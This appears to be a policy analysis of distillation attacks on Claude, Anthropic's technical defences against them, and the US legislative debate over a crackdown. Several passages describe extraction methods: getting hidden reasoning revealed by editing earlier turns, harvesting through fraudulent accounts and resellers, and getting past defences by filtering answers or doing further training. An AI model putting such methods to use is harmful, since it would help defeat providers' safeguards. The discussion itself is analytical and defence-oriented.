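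The provider can avoid most of these mistakes by waiting for repeated flags before banning anyone. Over 45 days, each account in the larger campaign would send 1,152 exchanges on average, and the detector would flag about 1,037 of them. An honest customer who sent as many would get about one flag.

That comparison assumes the detector wrongly flags honest customers at random. It would mostly flag those whose work resembles distillation, such as an exam company that asks Claude to mark thousands of scripts and explain each mark. Such a company might get hundreds of flags without doing anything wrong.

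Anthropic now uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by Xu (许) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This is close to the rate for Anthropic's safeguards against helping people develop biological weapons. Xu lists Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1 among the models the classifier protects.

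Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of using two stages in some of the company's other safeguards. A first classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange, and a slower, more accurate one checks only those the first flags. If the first stage wrongly flags 5% of honest exchanges and the second clears 98% of those, the system blocks only 0.1% of honest exchanges, and the provider runs the slower check on only about a twentieth of its traffic.

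A classifier can have a low false-positive rate and still miss most distillers, since one that never flagged anything would have a false-positive rate of zero.

### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers want Claude's reasoning traces more than its final answers. In Anthropic's measurements, Xu reports, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained only on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

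Summaries therefore made the copy worse, but it still solved nearly nine-tenths as many problems. These scores don't show how much the copy learned from the summaries, since a strong base model might have scored almost as well without training on Claude's output.

Hiding Claude's reasoning is not enough to protect it, because Claude needs it again later in the same conversation. Anthropic's API therefore returns the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, as a "thinking block". The customer's software cannot read the block but sends it back with the next message, along with the earlier messages, the list of tools Claude may use, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that a user could get Claude to reveal the reasoning in a block by editing the earlier part of the conversation.

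Under the new "preserved thinking" rule, the API checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without that earlier reasoning.

Under a second rule, which applies to some models, Claude can read a block only when the request comes from the account that created it or a linked account. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller will find it harder to continue with the same transcripts from a new account. The rule also protects honest customers who share a transcript without realising that it contains private information in encrypted form.

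| Models | Accounts that can no longer edit the conversation before a block | Can only the original or a linked account use the block? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |

The ban on editing also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. This spared established customers a sudden change but left the older models only partly protected. Xu says Anthropic also prevents older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones, since a weaker model may have weaker safeguards.

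### Changing the answers

Anthropic could also change Claude's answers to make them less useful for training other models. It wrote in February that it was developing such safeguards and that they would not make Claude worse for legitimate customers. This is difficult because a clear, correct answer is useful to both customers and distillers.

Jiang tested this approach in *DistillGuard* by applying nine versions of four defences to the same teacher's answers and training a new student on each. One defence had another model rewrite the answers, and another replaced some of them with plausible wrong ones. The others cut long answers short or removed the reasoning. Jiang also measured how much each defence reduced the teacher's own scores, as a guide to what honest customers would lose.

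The table shows the strongest version of each defence:

| Defence | Student: mathematics | Student: programming | Student: conversation (out of 10) | Fall in teacher's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Heavy rewriting | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
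| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |

Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics. In the other 26 combinations of defence and test, the student scored at least 93% as high as it did without any defence. Many of the small differences could be due to chance. The mathematics test, for example, had 500 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

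Giving wrong answers was an especially poor defense, reducing the teacher's mathematics score by about a quarter and the student's by only 1.2 percentage points. A distiller could also check answers and discard the wrong ones, which Jiang's simple attacker did not do.

The result for removing the reasoning probably exaggerates what Anthropic can achieve by hiding Claude's reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished solution should not make the answer wrong, so Jiang's procedure may also have lost or damaged many final answers. If it did the same to the training data, the student had few correct mathematics answers to learn from. Anthropic can hide Claude's reasoning and still give customers the answer Claude reached with it.

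Jiang's programming results also seem to conflict with Anthropic's, since removing the reasoning did not hurt Jiang's student model. But the tests are quite different, as Jiang's student models wrote short, self-contained functions. Fixing a bug in a large program takes many decisions about where to look and what to try, and the final code change doesn't show most of them.

Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. Copying may be easier between related models, so the defences might work better against a company that trains an unrelated model on Claude's outputs.

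#### Antidistillation sampling

A more sophisticated method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher chooses each token. It exploits the fact that a model can often continue a sentence in several acceptable ways, some of which are worse for a student to learn from. The provider gives each possible token v an adjusted score:

score(v) = log T(v) + λ × h(v)

T(v) is, as before, the probability the teacher assigns to token v, and h(v) is an estimate of how much training on that token would harm a student. The provider sets λ, the strength of the defence, and when λ is zero the teacher writes normally. Because the provider cannot inspect the distiller's student, it uses a small model of its own in place of the student to estimate h(v).

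Suppose the teacher assigns two words a probability of 50% each, and only the first would harm a student. If h is 1 for the first word and 0 for the second, and λ is 1, the teacher chooses the first word about 73% of the time. A nonsensical word with a probability of 0.01% would still be very rare after the same increase, so the text should remain readable. A higher λ strengthens the defence, but the teacher also makes more mistakes.

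The method takes extra computing power for every token, and its success depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the distiller's model. Newer methods change only the few reasoning steps that matter most to the answer, to keep the text more coherent. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, found that defences of this general kind lose much of their effect when the distiller trains the student further.

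These methods can only make the altered text somewhat less effective for training other models, because it has to remain useful to customers. Watermarks do not prevent copying, but they may help a provider prove it later without making the text less useful.

### Have the defences worked?

In October Anthropic published its first results for the new defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, based on "early evidence", that they cut harvested data by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". The two ranges are equivalent, but the second claim doesn't cover final answers, which a distiller could still collect.

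Xu reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning now face stricter usage limits.

Anthropic is measuring its own success and can count only the extraction it detects. If distillers found a method it didn't detect, its figures would look better. The range is also wide, since a 90% cut would leave a distiller with ten times as much data as a 99% cut.

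If all 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign had contained usable reasoning, and the new defences had blocked 90% to 99% of them, as Anthropic estimates, between 288,000 and 2.88 million would have remained. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distil R1 into its smaller models, so a company might still collect enough to train a useful student model, though it would have less choice about which examples to keep. If the defences blocked 99%, it would probably have to run the campaign for much longer.

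The defences may also have made distillation much more expensive. The answers in the Alibaba example would cost about $1.2 million at October prices. If a distiller now needs 10 to 100 times as many queries to get the same reasoning, they would cost $12 million to $120 million. Alibaba could still afford that, but a start-up might prefer to hire experts. This estimate assumes that each query now yields less, but some of the reduction may have come from distillers who stopped trying.

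If Anthropic's figures are right, its engineers appear to have reduced the extraction of Claude's reasoning more than any government measure has so far. This somewhat weakens the case for penalties on foreign companies, although Anthropic's defences protect only Claude.

#### The delay to GLM-5.5

The 26 November report on Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 was the first outside evidence that the defences had slowed a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic had already accused the company of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

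The evidence for the delay is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Two anonymous people told The Business Times about the delay, but only one blamed the safeguards, and only in part. Z.ai did not immediately respond. The newspaper nevertheless stated as fact that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts had slowed Chinese AI development, which is a broad claim to base on one anonymous person's account of one model.

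The source's motives are hard to judge without knowing who the source was. Someone at Z.ai might rather blame American safeguards than admit to engineering problems. But an insider giving that explanation would also be admitting that Z.ai had relied on distilling American models, which makes the claim somewhat more credible. An investor or a competitor would have less to lose by making the same claim.

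The size of GLM-5.5 could also explain the delay. It is about four times as large as the model underlying GLM-5.4, and developers often underestimate how long such a large step will take. But the timing fits Anthropic's account, because the preserved-thinking rule applied to accounts opened from the end of August. The report is modest evidence that the defences delayed Z.ai, but it doesn't show by how much.

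### What honest customers pay

Preserved thinking mainly inconveniences developers whose software rewrites an ongoing conversation. The most common kind of rewrite is compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary so that a long task fits within the amount of text Claude can handle. Other programs insert reminders into earlier messages or change the list of tools partway through.

Anthropic offers its own versions of some of these functions, including compaction and tool changes, but developers have to adapt their programs to use them. Developers can also avoid errors by letting the API drop the affected blocks, but Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary solution. Claude may then use significantly more output tokens, which the customer pays for. The rule also makes replies cheaper and faster when conversations are unchanged, because the API can reuse earlier work more often.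 People who use Anthropic's own apps, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

Customers can also be charged for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. Xu reports that since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for requests its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers. At a rate just under that limit, an honest customer who sends 10,000 requests would pay for about ten that were wrongly blocked. The charges would hardly matter, but a blocked request might disrupt a long automated task.

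#### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Customers can at least see when one of these safeguards blocks a request. In June, Anthropic announced a different kind of safeguard for Fable 5, aimed at people who used it to develop competing models. Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

Anthropic said it could do this by altering the customer's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction (a steering vector), or making small adjustments to the model's parameters. It estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

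The hidden safeguard was separate from Anthropic's defences against distillation, which it said would be visible. But the case for secrecy is the same for both. Users who see an error message know a safeguard has caught them and can try something else, but they may not notice slightly worse answers.

But honest customers may not notice either. A company whose project Anthropic misclassified would have no reason to complain, and might blame its own engineers for the poor results. Researchers who compare AI models could publish scores for Fable 5 that were too low. Whenever Fable 5 gave a bad answer, even customers whom the safeguard never affected might wonder whether Anthropic had made it worse on purpose.

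### What one company cannot do alone

If Anthropic protects Claude well, distillers can use another company's model. In October, Anthropic therefore urged other developers, cloud platforms and hosting services to build similar defences. These companies have a financial reason not to, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which Xu put at trillions of tokens. A trillion output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 would bring in $20 million at the October price, although input tokens are usually cheaper.

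A smaller provider might find that income harder to give up. It also benefits less from defending its model, since distillers want to learn from the strongest models and its lead may be small. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights can't defend it this way, because anyone who runs the model can record its full reasoning.

Companies can also detect more if they share what they know. Suppose a reseller uses one payment card for 12 accounts at each of three providers, and each provider investigates a card only when it finds more than 20 accounts on it. No provider would investigate the card on its own, but together they would find 36 accounts on it.

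Antitrust law still makes companies cautious about sharing information, as the limited exchange through the Frontier Model Forum showed. Warning competitors about a stolen payment card carries relatively little risk, because each company can decide how to respond. Agreeing with them on which customers to refuse, or on what to charge for blocked requests, would be riskier. But some of the most useful measures, such as a common standard for identity checks, would require agreement.

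Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly bans a start-up, the start-up can move its work to OpenAI or Google, but if all three companies rely on the same warning, it could lose access to every leading closed model at once. A sharing system would therefore need a quick way to correct errors, and companies would have to pass on the evidence behind a warning as well as the customer's name.

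## Would a crackdown harm open-weight developers and competition?

A crackdown limited to large-scale fraud would do little harm to honest open-weight developers, but a ban on training with other companies' models would harm them a great deal. Much of that harm would fall on American developers, whose open models also depend on such training. Amodei's request for action against "industrial-scale" distillation could lead to either kind of law, so his critics had reason to worry.

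### A ban in all but name?

Two days after Amodei's post, Mike Masnick attacked it in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), an article for the technology site Techdirt. He summarized Anthropic's position as opposing a ban on open-weight models but wanting to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He compared these models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and argued that restrictions would push developers to build on foreign models.

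Many developers already build on Chinese open-weight models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama.

Whether Masnick's charge is fair depends on the rule. The table applies three possible rules to models whose training is at least partly known. Lambert described two of these models, Nemotron and Olmo, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*.

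| Model | Teacher | Rule 1: no large-scale access by fraud | Rule 2: no breach of a closed model's terms | Rule 3: no training on any other company's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's Ministral 3 | Mistral's own model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | Largely Chinese open-weight models | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Olmo, from the research institute Ai2 | Open and closed models | Allowed | Doubtful | Forbidden |
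| Kimi K3, if Moonshot's account is true | Moonshot's own models | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kimi K3, if the White House is right | Claude Fable | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Masnick's charge fails if the rule bans only fraud, because anyone could still publish a model built without false accounts. It is close to true if the rule bans all training on other companies' models, because Nvidia and Ai2 could not have built their models as they did, while Anthropic could still distil Claude for its own use. H.R. 8283 resembles the middle rule, although it would penalise only foreign distillers.

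Lambert thinks it is obvious that no bill will ban open models outright, but he worries that legislators will create enough legal uncertainty or paperwork to make small contributors give up. So far this is only a worry. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Washington had relied on technical defences, procurement bans and support for American alternatives.

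Even the narrow rule would slow any open-weight developer that depends on fraud. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects that losing distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese laboratories. He thinks it would hurt independent laboratories most, since big technology companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos.

American users would feel some of that setback. In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Lambert estimates that a new model needs at least six months to gain many users. But the committees see dependence on China as a danger in itself. Some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has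 reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, whereas Linux has no owner who could impose such limits.

Masnick also wrote that a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety", because mandatory tests would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it. That is a good reply to Anthropic's February argument that distilled models lose their teacher's safeguards. It doesn't address Amodei's July argument, which was about how powerful China's models are, because nobody would submit a model trained in secret for the Chinese army to an American safety test.

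### Does it serve Anthropic's business?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own benefit, often through rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

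Sacks was complaining about state AI laws at the time. By August 2026 he was attacking the idea of a federal regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Masnick, not Sacks, applied the charge to distillation, writing that the crackdown "only serves to kneecap cheaper competition".

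Anthropic had money at stake. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and by August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov that Alibaba's alleged copying might make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt that its profits would last, and that he expected the doubts to matter more.

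Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, was less worried because he thought American businesses did not yet trust Chinese models. But the House committees reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, which suggests that he underestimated the competition. A crackdown that slowed those models could therefore benefit Anthropic a lot.

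Amodei wrote in July that protection from competition "has never been my goal". In August he added on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls such exemptions "the right structure" for safety testing, but says AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. Amodei proposed no exemption for distillation, and a threshold that spares start-ups would not necessarily spare Moonshot, one of the cheaper competitors Anthropic most needs to worry about.

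Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, found a further inconsistency. When Washington cut off access to Fable in June, Anthropic had defended itself with much the same argument as the open letter's.

Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't determine whether the policy is sound. If distillation helps an authoritarian army, it does so whether or not Anthropic profits from stopping it, and a badly written law would harm researchers even if Amodei's motives were pure. The commercial interest is a better reason to doubt claims for which the company is the only source, such as the number of exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, and to keep the company from writing the legal definitions.

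People outside the company have also argued for a crackdown. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed H.R. 8283, arguing that distillation lets China get around chip controls. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado (2026) adds that copied capabilities could help an adversary's army and intelligence services. She supports the bill but asks for substantial changes.

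*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, argues for a narrow crackdown. Fedasiuk wants sanctions on Chinese laboratories for "industrial-scale fraud", which he expects to slow Chinese progress but not stop it. He opposes a ban on distillation itself, partly because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Like Masnick, he argues that stopping distillation altogether would protect two or three frontier laboratories and harm every other developer.

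### AI companies trained on other people's work

After Anthropic's February accusations, Elon Musk wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Writers had in fact sued Anthropic, accusing it of downloading about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025, according to the article from Fudan University, a judge in California held that fair use, which allows some copying without permission, might cover training on lawfully obtained books. But the judge let the claims about the pirated copies go ahead, and Anthropic settled three months later for $1.5 billion.

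The court treated learning from a book and obtaining the book as separate acts. The same distinction works for distillation. A company that buys Claude's answers under its own name and trains on them resembles Anthropic training on books it had bought, while one that gets the answers through false accounts looks more like Anthropic downloading books from a pirate library.

A law against fraudulent access would therefore hold Chinese labs to roughly the standard that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, but banning the training itself would give Anthropic a protection that the court did not give the authors.

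The comparison fails in other respects. Authors own the copyright in their books, while AI companies probably own none in their models' answers, so the authors had the stronger complaint. But opening a Claude account, unlike buying a book, requires a promise not to use Claude to train a competitor. A distiller may also want a direct substitute for Claude, whereas Anthropic was not trying to replace any particular novel. Anthropic's past conduct also does not entitle anyone to defraud it, and the authors gain nothing when Moonshot copies Claude.

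Mishcon de Reya concludes that the industry's complaint needs "more explanation than it has received". Masnick avoids the inconsistency by defending both training on books and training on a model's answers, which he regards as forms of learning rather than theft.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson would write that view into law. Willison quotes Thompson's proposal to make the collection of training data fair use and to forbid terms of service that ban distillation, at least for American companies. This would help American open-weight developers and treat AI companies consistently. It would also weaken authors' position and prevent Anthropic from using its contracts to stop American rivals from copying Claude.

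Sokhansanj points out that frontier laboratories also learned from open-source software, published research and their own users' data. He argues that allowing them to learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from their models would concentrate economic power further.

#### The criticism from Fudan University

The Fudan article, published in May, accuses Americans of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained two early open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, on data derived from OpenAI's GPT models, but the article says Americans call it theft when Chinese companies do something similar. The comparison is fair about the technique but leaves out the false accounts. The article also argues that American companies want the government to protect their enormous investments from cheaper competitors, and that Chinese developers owe their progress to their own work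 on model design.

It nevertheless predicts that American measures could sharply raise costs in the late stages of training and cause a shortage of high-quality synthetic data (training examples written by models). Although it comes from a critic, this prediction implies that Chinese developers get something valuable from American models.

According to the article, the pressure should make Chinese developers more inventive in the longer term. Kevin Xu has similarly suggested to Lambert that companies that rely on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. If so, a successful crackdown might eventually produce stronger competitors. That is a guess about the distant future, though, and losing the training data would slow Chinese companies now.

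### Research, start-ups and synthetic data

Distillation is common in American research and business. Toner told the Senate that academics often distil commercial models, and that people largely consider this legitimate if the researchers aren't building a commercial rival. Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini in some way.

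Documented harm to open-weight developers is scarce. Lambert writes that AI companies have mostly not enforced their bans on training competing models. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting a company's accounts. Open-source developers used to worry deeply about losing access, he adds, so some may have avoided certain projects. This effect is hard to measure because a researcher who drops an idea for fear of a ban leaves no record of it.

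The evidence of pressure on companies that use Chinese models is clearer. To learn how and why American companies were adopting the models, the House committees requested documents and briefings for their November report from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. A small start-up would find it harder to spare the lawyers and time needed to answer Congress.

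Anysphere's case also shows how hard it can be to trace a model's origins. The company launched its Composer 2 model in March but did not admit that it was built on Kimi K2.5 until developers found the Kimi name in the software's replies. It said only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to train K2.5, Composer 2 may also have benefited from them, although Anysphere had no part in collecting them.

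Lambert describes a longer chain, in which a developer has GPT write a first batch of examples and uses them to train a small model that turns PDF files into clean text. The small model then converts a huge number of documents, and the developer trains a new language model on the resulting text. Whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT depends on the definition, and a broad ban would force courts to decide. Even a developer who never used GPT could not be sure of complying, because the public internet already contains many of GPT's answers.

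A law could instead require developers to get permission from a model's owner before distilling it. The Free Press (2026) reports that Apple pays Google to distil Gemini into a smarter Siri. Apple can afford that, but a university laboratory might not. Under such a law, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would decide who could use their models to build a competitor, and at what price.

Restrictions on Chinese models themselves would harm research in a different way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones. Lambert warned in *6 months to live for open models* (July 2026) that government action could make open models "a permanent second class citizen". A rule that punished only fraud and left published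 models alone would cause neither harm.

Toner argued that a government or company that concentrates on distillation may neglect worse problems, such as Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks. She warned that measures aimed solely at distillation could easily be "harmful on net".

### How the wording of a law would decide the harm

A query limit alone would be a poor way to tell industrial distillation from academic work. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, while Lambert puts a typical set of distillation prompts at about a million. An open academic project could therefore be several times larger than a campaign that Anthropic calls industrial. A limit high enough to allow the academic project would also allow DeepSeek's campaign, and larger distillers could get around it by dividing their queries among several resellers.

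Deception is a better way to tell the two cases apart. Maldonado would require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. That test would protect a researcher who queries Claude openly, and also someone who lies about their location just to use it. H.R. 8283, as introduced, would require only a breach of terms that forbid training. Maldonado objects that such terms are private contracts, which vary between companies and change often. Anthropic could in effect widen the scope of a federal sanctions law by changing its terms.

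Intent is harder to prove, and the bill lets officials infer it from the pattern of queries. But a company that tests its new model against Claude before a launch may also send a burst of similar queries about a few skills. Maldonado wants explicit exemptions for academic research, open-source development and security testing. She would also require the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names. The bill already exempts training that complies with the model owner's terms or that the owner has authorised, but this lets Anthropic and OpenAI decide which research is legitimate.

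People who only download a finished model need separate treatment. They took no part in any fraud, but sanctions on the model's developer could affect them, as could a procurement rule on "derivative models" like the one in the Senate's defence bill. The House committees note that a company can adapt and rename a Chinese model, then include it in another product without disclosing its origin. A customer several steps away may have no way to find out.

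A law could protect such users by punishing only those who knowingly took part in the fraud. The analyst writing in Just Security recommends that any sanctions on a developer include licences and wind-down periods to limit the disruption. The committees say replacing a model can take months of work. Without a wind-down period, sanctions could shut down an American product overnight while costing Moonshot little, since many users of its weights pay it nothing.
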